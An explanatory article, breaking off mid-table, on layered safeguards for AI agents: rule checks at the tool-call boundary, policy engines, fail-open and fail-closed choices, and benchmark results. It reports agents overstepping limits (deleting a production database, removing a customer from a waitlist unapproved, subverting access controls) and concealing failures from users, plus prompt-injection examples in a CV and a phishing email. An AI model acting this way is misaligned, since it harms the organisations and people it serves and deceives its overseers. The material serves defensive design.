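# Layered controls for deployed AI agents: rule checks, anomaly detection, human review and incident drills

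## What does an AI agent do for an organisation, and why control it in layers?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps through software tools to complete a task. A chatbot can explain refund terms to a customer, but an agent can also look up the order, compare it with the terms and issue the refund. Because an agent works on live records, a mistake can immediately take money out of an account or put a patient in the wrong queue. No known safeguard catches every mistake, or every attack an outsider can make through an agent, so organisations combine several that work in different ways. Security engineers call these safeguards layers and the practice defence in depth.

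In procurement, an agent might read a department's request for forty laptops, compare the quotes on file and create a purchase order with an approved supplier. In triage, which means sorting cases by urgency and sending each to the right place, a clinic's agent might read intake messages and move one that mentions chest pain to the top of the nurse's list. A security team's agent might close duplicate alerts and pass any unusual one to an analyst. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes commercial help-desk agents that classify support tickets, route them to a team and handle common requests such as password resets on their own. In customer service, an agent might cancel an airline booking and refund the fare.

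*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 respondents that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The shares for single functions are much lower: 12% for IT, 9% for service operations, and 5% for supply chain and inventory management, according to *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* in the trade publication IDM. These figures are self-reported, and "scaling" doesn't specify how much an agent may do without a person watching. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that agents facing the public mostly had narrow jobs,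 such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. Rules are far easier to write for an agent that only answers queries from a returns handbook than for one that may do anything.

### From proposal to action

A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model, so the system runs in a loop of planning, acting and observing. The model requests an action through a tool call, a structured message to another system, such as "create purchase order" with the supplier, item and amount filled in. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the research, describes this loop with an added validation step. The system collects an observation and retrieves relevant stored information, the model proposes an action, and the system validates the proposal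 before the tool executes.

The action boundary is the point between an agent proposing a tool call and the call being executed. Until then, a bad call is only text that the organisation can discard without harm, but executing it can change a record. The risk depends on the call. Xu separates low-risk queries that only read data from writes and payments that are hard to reverse, and reserves extra verification or human confirmation for the latter.

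A small case from August 2026 shows the difference. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, discussed an ABC News report that an AI assistant had changed entries in a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe (ASD, 2026). The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list, a step that its user had not explicitly approved and that it could not undo.

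Whether a forbidden action goes through also depends on the tool the agent calls. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) compares two cancellation tools. The retail tool is self-enforcing. It checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid, and otherwise returns an error and changes nothing. The airline tool may check only that the reservation exists before marking it cancelled, even where the fare class, the timing or an already flown segment rules the cancellation out. Such a tool is policy-permissive, meaning that it executes any well-formed call, including one that breaks the organisation's policy.

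A policy-permissive tool can carry out an action that violates policy without returning an error. The agent may then report that it has completed the task, and a manager who reads the transcript finds nothing wrong. Reddy and colleagues call this a silent policy violation, and silent failures made up most of the failures they observed when they ran a cheap model on airline tasks. Software written for trained staff can be permissive because the staff are supposed to know the policy. When an agent uses the same software, the policy has to come from another source.

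### Guidance and enforcement

The easy way to set rules for an agent is to write them in ordinary language ("never refund more than £200 without approval") in the prompt, as standing instructions that the model receives with every task. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" policy enforcement, because the organisation is asking the model to comply and cannot force it to.

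Baracaldo, a security researcher at IBM, rates a policy by how precisely someone can define it, and a mechanism by whether it guarantees the result. A list of forbidden words is precise, and a text match enforces it every time, which makes the enforcement hard. "Prevent hateful speech" is imprecise, and the best available mechanism is a trained classifier that will sometimes be wrong, which makes the enforcement soft. Baracaldo accepts both pairings, but objects when an organisation has a precise rule and a hard mechanism available and relies on the prompt instead. Her example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Her source is a blog post, so the details may be unreliable, but the situation it describes is ordinary. The agent had the technical ability to delete the data, and the only safeguard was a written instruction.

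Models follow the instructions in their prompt much of the time, but their output is probabilistic, and ordinary problems can make them deviate from those instructions. Baracaldo cites an experiment by Rishi Jha and colleagues in which agents ran into simulated faults, such as a missing file, without anyone attacking them. Of the runs that hit such a fault, 64.7% led to dangerous actions, including unauthorised reconnaissance and subverting access controls. In over half of these dangerous failures, the agent never told the user.

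*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that combines guidance with enforcement. Its "Tool Guide" adds compliance notes to the tool descriptions that the model reads, which influences what the model is likely to propose. Its "Tool Approval" scans the code that the agent has generated and, if the code calls a sensitive tool, stops execution until approval arrives. An administrator can make that approval automatic, so the strength of this control depends on its settings.

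The prompt is still useful. Baracaldo recommends written instructions as guidance, and an agent given the refund limit will presumably propose fewer refunds that a later check has to block. Soft enforcement is also the only option for some policies, such as keeping a polite tone, though not for a refund limit.

### Prompt injection

Instructions in a prompt are also weak because other people can add to them. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads, in order to redirect it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may act on that line as if the recruiter had written it.

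David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn security staff against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In SQL injection, a much older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, which includes both the company's instructions and the stranger's CV. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

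This is a problem for business agents because most of their job is reading text from outsiders, such as supplier quotes, patient messages, support tickets and complaints. ASD's guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. David C argues that filters for suspicious phrases do little, since an attacker can keep rewording them. He advises designers to assume that the model can be fooled, ask what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools, and then limit those tools with safeguards that contain no language model. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

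### Least privilege and segregation of duties

Limiting an agent's tools applies least privilege, an old principle of computer security that each user or program should have only the permissions its task requires. An agent that routes support tickets needs to read tickets and change the field that names the assigned team, but it does not need to reset an administrator's password.

David C repeats a stricter version from an online discussion among developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent that reads email from the public could then use only the tools that the organisation would give to a member of the public. The rule is appealingly simple, but applied literally it would stop a procurement agent from placing an order after reading the supplier's quote. An organisation can instead have one agent read quotes and fill in a form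 with fixed fields, and a separate component place orders from the form. This arrangement protects the organisation only to the extent that the fields restrict what can pass through them.

Splitting work in this way has a precedent in accounting called segregation of duties, which means that no single person should control a transaction from beginning to end. The clerk who adds a supplier to the ledger does not also approve that supplier's invoices, so fraud using a fictitious supplier requires two people to collude. Reid and colleagues list minimum permissions and separated duties among the human practices that organisations can extend to agents. They also point out that agents differ from staff because an organisation can run many agents from one specification, and a flaw in the specification then appears in all of them. If one copy of a model raises an order and a second copy approves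 it, the approval adds little independent judgement. Baracaldo similarly advises against using a model as its own guard.

Permissions are also too coarse to catch some violations. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a framework for testing checks on tool calls, includes only violations that use a permitted tool, as when an agent may transfer money but proposes an amount over the limit. A list of allowed tools cannot distinguish that transfer from one within the limit. Doing so requires a rule check, which is a deterministic test at the action boundary. It looks at the arguments of the call, gives the same answer for the same inputs and uses no language model.

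### Controls that prevent, detect and respond

Permissions and rule checks are preventive controls because they act before anything has changed. Human review is also preventive when a person must approve an action in advance. Model monitoring and anomaly detection are used to detect problems. Monitoring continuously measures an agent's answers and decisions, sometimes with the help of other models, while anomaly detection flags behaviour that departs from a learned or stated norm, such as a supplier's invoices suddenly doubling. The response once something has gone wrong includes halting the agent, undoing what staff can undo and telling the people affected. In announcing its guidance, ASD (2026) asks for several of these controls together: strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight, with agents confined to low-risk tasks and introduced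 step by step.

Penetration tests and incident drills do not fit the scheme neatly. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to make a system fail, and a drill is a rehearsal of the response to a failure. Neither stops a bad order as it happens. Reid and colleagues have a separate category, assurance, for activities that check whether the other controls work, and another, foundational controls, for those the rest depend on, such as logging. An organisation that keeps no record of an agent's tool calls has little evidence for detecting a failure or investigating it afterwards.

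| Layer | What it observes | When it acts | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent's identity and the tool or record it requests | At every call, before execution | A wrong amount or wrong recipient in a permitted call |
| Rule checks | The tool call, its arguments and current records | At the action boundary | Anything that no rule covers, or that the records have wrong |
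| Model monitoring | Answers, decisions and the sequence of tool calls | During the task or soon after | Facts held in systems that neither the agent nor the monitor reads |
| Anomaly detection | Patterns across many orders, cases or suppliers | Once there is enough activity to compare | Harm that resembles normal business |
| Human review | The proposed action and the evidence on the screen | Before execution, or later on a sample | Whatever the screen omits or the reviewer has no time to read |
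| Penetration tests | The behaviour of the whole system under a staged attack | Before launch and at intervals | Weaknesses that the testers did not try, and later changes |
| Incident response and drills | Alerts, logs and complaints; in a drill, a simulated failure | After a failure; drills come beforehand | Failures that nobody has noticed |

Layering these controls helps only to the extent that they miss different failures, and the last column gives some reason to think they can. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that look normal and have the user's approval but break the organisation's policy because the model never received the deciding fact. Suppose the legal department suspended a supplier yesterday and recorded it only in the supplier register. A rule check that reads the register will stop the agent from ordering from that supplier today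 if the lookup succeeds, whereas a better prompt will not. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, warns against treating a failed lookup as a finding, such as assuming there is no capacity when a facility database times out. Song proposes recording the failure as a failure and letting the agent either withhold the action and name the missing evidence or pass the decision to an accountable person.

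## How does a rule check outside the model stop a forbidden action?

A rule check runs between the model and its tools, so it can stop a forbidden call before the tool receives it. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a ticket, and the agent proposes a call to the cancellation tool with the booking number. The check intercepts the call, looks up the booking and applies the airline's rule to the record. It then lets the call through, refuses it with a reason or passes it to a member of staff.

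Reddy and colleagues call such a check a gate and define it as a function:

`g(tool, arguments, state) → allow or reject`

The tool is the action that the agent has requested, the arguments are the details it filled in, and the state is whatever the organisation's records contain at that moment. The function changes no records and reads only data that the agent could also have read. A simplified, made-up rule for cancellations might run as follows, with the software stopping at the first line that applies:

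```
cancel_reservation(booking)
  reject         if any flight on the booking has departed
  allow          if the customer booked less than 24 hours ago
  allow          if the fare is refundable
  ask a person   if the booking includes travel insurance
  reject         in every other case
```

The insurance line goes to a person because the record shows that the customer bought insurance, but not whether the insurer covers their reason for cancelling.

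### Intercepting the call and reading the records

The check has to cover every route to the tool. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a service that runs the check in a gateway, a server that the agent's tool calls pass through. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service evaluates each request before the agent can use the tool, however a developer has written the agent. The service checks only requests sent through the gateway, so if a developer has also given the agent a password for the booking database, the agent can change a booking without a check.

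In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present a monitor called FORGE. They state that for FORGE to work, it must receive an action before the action has any outside effect, and the facts supplied to it must describe the situation accurately.

A check should read the records directly so that it uses accurate data. If it took the booking time from the agent's arguments, it would use the same false time whenever a customer had misled the agent. In one task used by Reddy and colleagues, the customer gives a false booking time to obtain a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. In runs with two OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, the agent handled this task correctly 16 times out of 16 with checks and at most once in 16 without them.

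The state can include what the agent did earlier in the session. One check in that experiment blocks any change to a record that the agent has not yet read. FORGE keeps a fuller history that links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. With that history, a rule can refuse an email to an outside address if the email depends on both an untrusted supplier document and a confidential file, and permit the same email if it depends only on public information. A rule that checked only the email call could not distinguish these cases.

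Guards can easily miss violations of rules about the order of steps. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guard whose rules its developers verified with the proof-checking system Lean, and compares that guard with two others, ToolSafe and Progent. In the comparison, ToolSafe let through 28 forbidden calls and Progent let through 41. Most of these calls broke a rule about sequence or current state, for instance by changing a phone line before the agent had identified the customer.

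### Refusing a call or asking a person

When a check blocks a call, the tool never receives it, and the agent gets a structured message with the reason instead of a result. The agent can then try something else, such as offering the customer a change of date. The content of the message may matter a good deal. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement they measured could come from the information in the message, and they did not test an uninformative refusal for comparison.

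Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, can return structured data as well as a yes or no, so a rule can name the manager whose approval a call needs. If the software returns only allow or deny, the approval can be stored as a record that the rule checks. Palumbo and colleagues, whose function returns only those two verdicts, give a rule that denies a protected call if no approval exists for it. The agent's first attempt fails, a manager approves the action, and the same call passes when the agent repeats it.

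*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reserves a class of rules for cases like this, including calls where the origin of an argument is uncertain. It reaches its verdicts by fixed rules but uses a language model to supply some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A wrong fact from that model produces a wrong verdict, so ActGov is only partly a rule check in the strict sense. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) builds user confirmation into the software that runs the agent and claims no formal guarantee of safety.

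### Policy engines

An organisation with three agents that issue refunds won't want to maintain three copies of the refund limit. A policy engine stores the rules apart from the applications and answers whether a given request complies. AWS developed one of the languages for writing such rules, Cedar, which is open source. A Cedar request names who is asking, the action, the resource it affects and the context, which holds further details such as an amount. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* sets up a refund tool with a single rule, which in shortened form reads:

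```
permit process_refund when amount < 1000
```

A rule check can block any action that no rule permits, an approach engineers call default deny. If the rules permit a $500 refund but neither permit nor forbid a $2,000 one, the check allows the first and blocks the second. This protects an organisation from actions that nobody thought to prohibit, but it also blocks legitimate actions that nobody thought to permit.

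According to its documentation, the Cedar engine denies a request if any forbid rule applies to it. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one permit rule applies and denies it if none does. A company could permit orders under £5,000 and forbid orders with suspended suppliers. If staff later added permit rules for new departments, the engine would still deny any order with a suspended supplier.

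AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that an "unless" clause on a forbid rule only defines when the prohibition doesn't apply. If a rule forbids refunds over $500 unless the user is a manager, a manager's refund still fails if no separate rule permits it.

The made-up cancellation rule depends on the order of its lines. If the 24-hour line came first, a customer who booked this morning and flew at noon could cancel this evening. In Cedar, the departed-flight line would be a forbid rule and the next two lines would be permit rules. The engine would then give the same answer whatever their order. Cedar's designers report on the AWS Security Blog that they used automated reasoning to prove that rule order doesn't matter, that requests are denied unless a rule permits them, and that forbid rules override permit rules. Reddy and colleagues run their checks in sequence and stop at the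 first refusal. Since any refusal blocks the call, the order of the checks affects only which reason the agent receives.

Proofs of this kind show how rules combine, but they don't show whether a rule expresses what the organisation meant. The example in *Understanding Cedar policies* requires refunds to be "$500 or less", but the rule printed beneath it allows only amounts below $500. Because the check is deterministic, it would wrongly reject every refund of exactly $500.

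OPA leaves more of these decisions to the people who use it. An application sends OPA a description of the request, OPA returns an answer, and the application has to act on it. Whoever writes the rules has to set default deny with the line `default allow := false`. If that line is missing and no rule applies, the answer is "undefined", not "false". An application that blocks calls only on an explicit "false" would let the request through.

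A rule engine can evaluate only the data it receives. In the AWS service, a rule's conditions can refer to the tool's arguments and the user's login token. That is enough to cap a single refund, but a cancellation rule also needs the fare class and departure time, so the developer must have trusted software fetch them from the booking system. The refund cap would still allow three $900 refunds to the same customer, unless the request includes a running total and a rule limits it.

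A policy engine can also give an agent fewer powers than the person it works for. Engineers on Oracle A-Team describe a prototype that puts OPA behind another check, which compares each action with the user's original request. If a user asks to see a sales report, the agent may read the file but not delete it, even if the user has permission to delete it. The team's post gives no test results.

### Failing open and failing closed

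A check may produce no decision because the booking database times out, a rule contains a bug, or the policy engine is down. *Operations*, an Open Policy Agent (OPA) guide for administrators, defines the two usual responses. Software fails open if it treats a missing decision as permission, and fails closed if it treats it as a refusal. The developers of the calling software have to choose between these in advance, because an engine that has stopped responding can't. The guide also warns that an OPA server that downloads its rules over the network can begin answering before the rules arrive, and until then every answer is "undefined". Administrators can avoid this by sending no requests until OPA's health check confirms that the rules have loaded.

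Reddy and colleagues designed their checks to fail open. If a check crashes, the software records the error and executes the agent's call, so that a programming mistake in the check doesn't block legitimate work. This is reasonable in an experiment, but in live use a bug in the cancellation check silently restores the problem the check was meant to prevent. Microsoft's open-source toolkit for governing agents does the opposite, refusing the call if any error occurs during evaluation, according to an online summary, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*.

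Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, so a skipped permit rule fails closed because it grants nothing, while a skipped forbid rule fails open because it blocks nothing. Suppose a rule forbids orders from any supplier whose status is "suspended". If a supplier's record has no status field, the rule produces an error, Cedar skips it, and the order goes ahead if some permit rule covers it. Cedar's designers considered refusing every request when any rule has an error, but rejected this because adding one faulty rule to a hundred working ones could stop the whole application. Cedar reports the errors with its answer, so the application can decide to refuse the request. That seems the safer choice when the forbid rules protect payments.

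Failing closed can also cause serious damage. Jetstack's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes an upgrade of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs an organisation's applications. During the upgrade, the cluster's control software had to update one of its own settings, but the update needed an answer from an OPA check that had stopped responding. The update timed out and the upgrade halted. Machines then had trouble reporting that they were healthy, and the automatic repair system began recreating them. The *failing closed* page in the documentation for Gatekeeper, which applies OPA rules to Kubernetes, warns that this setting can leave a cluster unable to repair itself automatically.

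OPA's guide advises weighing how likely the check is to return no decision against the harm of wrongly allowing or refusing an action. Most refunds can wait until the check is working again, since an hour's delay does little harm and a person can deal with the backlog. If the check on a clinic's triage agent goes down, the software should probably still let the agent move a message about chest pain up the nurse's list, and should refuse to let it move any message down.

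Organisations can measure how often a rule would block calls before enforcing it. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a setting in which the AWS service records the rules' decision on each call but blocks nothing. In its console, AWS recommends testing rules in this mode to avoid unintended refusals. The rules offer no protection until someone switches the service to enforcement.

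### An experiment with an airline's agent

Reddy and colleagues tested such checks on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers under a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, and the score depends on whether the database is correct at the end. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, and attempted each of the 50 tasks five times with the checks and five times without. The four checks covered cancellations, baggage allowances, changes to the number of passengers and changes to records that the agent had not read.

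Without the checks, the agent succeeded in 29.6% of its runs. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had returned an error. That 78% includes mistakes that break no rule, such as booking a permitted flight on the wrong day, so it is an upper limit on the share of failures that were silent violations. When the checks were on, they blocked at least one call in 83 of the 250 runs, though some of those blocks were mistaken.

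Violations seem to be rarer in some other business settings. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on customer relationship management software. Agents violated at least one prohibition in 8.8% of the 2,640 runs on tasks with explicit prohibitions. Most failures on those tasks occurred because the agent got required work wrong or left it out, and a check that only blocks calls can't supply missing work.

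With the four checks, the airline agent's success rate rose by 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2), to 42.0%. The team repeated the comparison with new random seeds and 15 runs per task, and success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Tripling the runs left the interval almost as wide, from 4.1 to 21.3, presumably because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks. The replication makes it unlikely that the gain on these tasks was luck, but it can't show that the gain would carry over to other tasks.

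Consistency improved by more than the average success rate. The agent completed 4 of the 50 tasks (8.0%) on all five attempts without the checks, and 13 (26.0%) with them. This figure is more relevant to an airline, which handles each customer's request once and can't pick the best of five attempts. The agent still performed poorly, failing in 58% of its runs with all the checks in place.

### Where the gain came from

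A check changes a run only when it blocks a call, so any real benefit should appear on tasks where a check blocked something. There were 26 such tasks, and success on them rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, success rose by 5.0 points, with an interval that includes zero. Weighting each group by its share of the tasks gives the overall gain:

26/50 × 19.2 + 24/50 × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

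The 2.4 points from tasks without a block are probably due to chance, because the software executed every call on those tasks unchanged. The effect of the checks is therefore closer to 10 points than to 12.

The team also audited each check separately, including a fifth, on basic economy fares, that it had left out of the main experiment. It compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted a block as correct if the reference solution did not include that call. Precision is the share of blocks that were correct. The last column gives the change in the success rate when the team removed that check from the set of five.

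| Check | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Precision | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy (not in the main experiment) | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The cancellation check made no mistakes in 161 blocks, but 40 of the baggage check's 42 blocks were mistakes. A real airline using the baggage check would have turned away customers who were entitled to what they asked for. Both checks are deterministic and come from the same policy. An organisation that counted only the blocks could not tell which check was reliable.

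Reddy and colleagues attribute almost the whole gain to the cancellation check. The audit supports this better than the removal test does, since removing the check lowered success by only 2 points, compared with a total gain of 12.4. The passenger check was right all nine times, yet success rose when the team removed it. The agent may have failed to recover from correct refusals, or the difference may be noise. The audit doesn't measure recall, the share of real violations that the checks caught, so it doesn't show how many forbidden calls went through.

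The retail part of the same benchmark served as a control because its tools largely enforce the rules themselves, so checks should add nothing there. With checks, success on eight retail tasks went from 40 of 64 runs to 37 of 64, a difference well within chance. The small loss came largely from a bug in one check, which blocked corrected second attempts that the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, BFCL, whose tools also tend to report bad calls as errors, a check blocked nothing in 200 tasks. A developer who controls the tool's code can put the rule in the tool and needs no separate check.

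The team ran a smaller test with gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, though OpenAI has since released newer ones. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the interval for that 10.4-point gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and the test was not replicated, so the true gain could be close to zero. The checks blocked a call in 43 of 250 runs, spread over 18 tasks, and the success rate on those tasks doubled from 33.3% to 66.7%. However, success fell on three of them, which suggests that checks chosen for one model can hinder another.

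### Results from other tests

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built a similar gate from the same airline policy and found a similar gain. The gate raised the success rate of an agent based on a 235-billion-parameter model from 39% to 54%. A smaller agent gained nothing because it rarely broke the policy. The gate's benefit seems to depend more on how often an agent attempts forbidden actions than on the size of its model. An organisation could get a rough estimate of that rate for its own agent by first running the gate in log-only mode.

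The same team compared enforcement with several forms of guidance on simulated procurement projects, in which an agent had to carry out steps such as requesting quotes and selecting a vendor. Using only the conversation, the large agent completed 38% of the projects without error. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and an explicit instruction at each turn (for example, "already done") raised it to 84%. Adding a gate that refused any step that broke the plan raised it to 98%. In one case, the agent repeated a delivery-insurance step after the user mentioned it, although the checklist marked it as done, which would be equivalent to a purchasing department placing a duplicate order. When the team let the agent reason before each turn, the difference between instructing it and enforcing the plan was no longer statistically significant.

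With enforcement, the result depended on the gate's own records. A simple script that attempted every step on request, with no understanding of the project, scored 99% behind the gate. But on a benchmark where the agent had to recognise from free text when to act, the gate enforced a language model's judgement even when it was wrong. The smaller agent did worse with this gate than with no help.

On τ²-bench, *LEANGUARD* lowered the overall success rate from 86.5% to 82.2%. Success fell by 11.9 points in retail and 3.7 in airline, but rose by 3.1 in telecoms. The retail loss fits the control experiment of Reddy and colleagues, but the airline loss conflicts with the gain they found, possibly because the agents in the *LEANGUARD* test started from a much higher success rate. A check had fewer failures to prevent, but each mistaken block could still spoil a run that would have succeeded. An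 organisation may accept a loss of a few points in exchange for stopping forbidden refunds, but it shouldn't expect rule checks to raise the success rate.

### Limits of rule checks

A check can enforce a rule only if the call and the records show whether the rule is met. *PROBE* (2026), a study of how to audit agents for compliance, gives a rough idea of how many rules qualify. Deterministic code could test 16 of its 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking service, including passenger limits and minimum connection times. The other four required judging language, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a change or whether the agent had disclosed internal pricing. The researchers specified these policies with their tests in mind, so a policy document written for human staff probably contains a larger share of rules of this kind. Some organisations have a second model judge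 what code can't decide.

A correct refusal doesn't complete the customer's request. On one airline task, a check repeatedly blocked the agent with the same refusal, and the agent failed all five attempts. An organisation can limit such failures by passing a case to a person after, say, two refusals.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the airline checks from the airline's policy, but they chose and tested them on the same 50 tasks. A fairer test would freeze the checks and apply them to new tasks. The gain also depended heavily on the choice of tasks. It was 30.0 points instead of 12.4 on eight tasks selected because they were rich in violations. The team searched for a second benchmark where the tools permit violations and the tasks provoke them, but found none that met all its criteria.

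The team also didn't test the easiest alternative, stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt. That could help where the agent had overlooked a rule. It wouldn't help with the customer who lied about the time of booking, because the agent could follow the rule and still cancel the ticket.

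## How is a written policy turned into rules that work?

Reddy and colleagues wrote their four airline checks by hand. A real returns policy or purchasing manual can run to hundreds of sentences, and its writers usually expect staff to fill the gaps with common sense. Someone has to decide which sentences software can enforce, then write each one as a condition on a tool call. A language model can draft the rules, but many of its drafts don't work, and a rule check will consistently enforce a faulty rule.

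### Which requirements can become rules

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a way to sort requirements before anyone writes code. A requirement suits a rule at the action boundary if the software can observe everything the rule depends on before the action, if the rule is precise enough to give one answer, and if applying it takes little ethical or social judgement. The case is stronger when the action is hard to undo, because a later audit would come too late. Koch applies these criteria to an imaginary procurement agent:

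| Requirement | Fit for a run-time rule | Where the organisation enforces it | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders go only to approved vendors | High | A restricted vendor directory, plus a check of the vendor's ID before the order | Log of the lookup, the decision and the order |
| Purchases above €5,000 need human approval | High | A check that holds the call until approval arrives | The approval, the requester's identity and the time |
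| The agent uses only the systems that procurement needs | High to medium | Narrow permissions, plus checks on particular tools | Permissions granted and actions refused |
| Supplier ranking stays "fair, explainable, and contestable" | Low | Design of the ranking, audits, and human review of exceptions | Audit reports and a register of exceptions |
| Staff can attribute and replay every change | Medium to high | Logging during the task and storage afterwards | Full trace of calls, arguments, results and decisions |

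The vendor rule works because the call contains the vendor's ID and the approved list exists before the order is placed. No database field records whether a ranking is fair. A company could substitute a precise rule, such as a cap on each supplier's share of orders, but that would enforce a different requirement.

For each control, Koch asks for seven entries: who acts, the type of action, the resource it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence and the accountable owner. A team in a hurry could easily skip the last two, but without a log, an auditor can't tell whether the check ran on a particular order, and without an owner, nobody is responsible for removing a vendor that has lost its approval. Koch has not tested the method, and two people might well score the same requirement differently.

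Staff who can't program can still set the simpler rules. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends a library of templates, such as one that requires approval for a chosen type of action, so that a compliance officer only has to select a template and fill in the values.

### Drafting rules with a language model

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler, software that translates a written policy into rule checks. It works in four passes, and only the second uses a language model.

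1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model maps each clause to candidate rules. It has to choose the condition from a fixed list and name the tools that the rule should guard. Because the model's answers vary, the compiler runs this pass five times.
3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code compares each candidate with the definitions of the tools and repairs or rejects candidates that can't work. It then drops any rule that most of the five runs didn't produce.
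4. **Materialise.** The compiler writes the remaining rules to a file, each with the policy sentence it came from, and reports every repair and rejection.

For example, from the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the model drafts a rule that blocks the tool for updating a reservation's flights when the cabin is basic economy. The third pass confirms that the condition is on the list, that the tool exists, and that its arguments include the reservation number needed to look up the cabin.

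People still have to write the list of conditions and the code that evaluates each one. For the three customer-service domains in the study, the list had 34 entries. The compiler connects clauses to conditions and tools, which an organisation would otherwise have to redo whenever the policy changed.

A rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition is true, or a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition becomes true. If a fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through (fails open) and a precondition blocks it (fails closed). The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. The gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't satisfy a confirmation rule by claiming that the user has agreed.

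### Defects in the drafted rules

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The agent can only authenticate a customer by looking them up by email or by name and postcode, and the rule blocked both lookup tools, so no customer could have got past the first step. The third pass detects such a deadlock by comparing the tools that a rule guards with the tools that can satisfy it, and it removes any tool that appears in both groups.

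The team counted what happened to every candidate:

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Repaired: blocked the tools that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Repaired: demanded confirmation for read-only lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Needed an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Rejected: no tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: covered every tool and couldn't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
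| Rejected: no majority across the five runs | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

Only 10 of the 79 airline candidates and 5 of the 53 retail candidates became separate rules, but most of the others were duplicates, which is expected when a model reads the same policy five times. The share of candidates with a structural defect is a better measure of failure. It was 36.7% (29 of 79) for airline and 13.2% (7 of 53) for retail. The model never named a tool that didn't exist, so a search for invented tool names would have found none of these defects.

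The team tested the third pass by drawing a new set of candidates with all its checks switched off. Without the checks, 8 of the compiler's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 retail rules could never work. With them on, none of its rules had this problem. A much larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required authentication in the airline system, which has no authentication tools, so the rule would have blocked every call.

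The third pass examines rules one at a time, so two rules that are each sound can still deadlock each other. It also can't make the model's drafts repeatable. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which translates access policies into rules for Open Policy Agent, compiles and tests its output but notes that repeated runs on the same sentence may produce different valid rules. An organisation should therefore store and review the generated rules themselves.

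### Results for airline and retail

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench, the benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used. The main agent ran on Gemma, a small open model, and the team repeated the airline test with Llama, a larger one. The team measured violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules so that the compiled rules weren't used to check themselves. The table covers only calls that change a record, and the column of permitted calls comes from subtracting the violations.

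| Test | State-changing calls | Violations | Rate | Permitted calls | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
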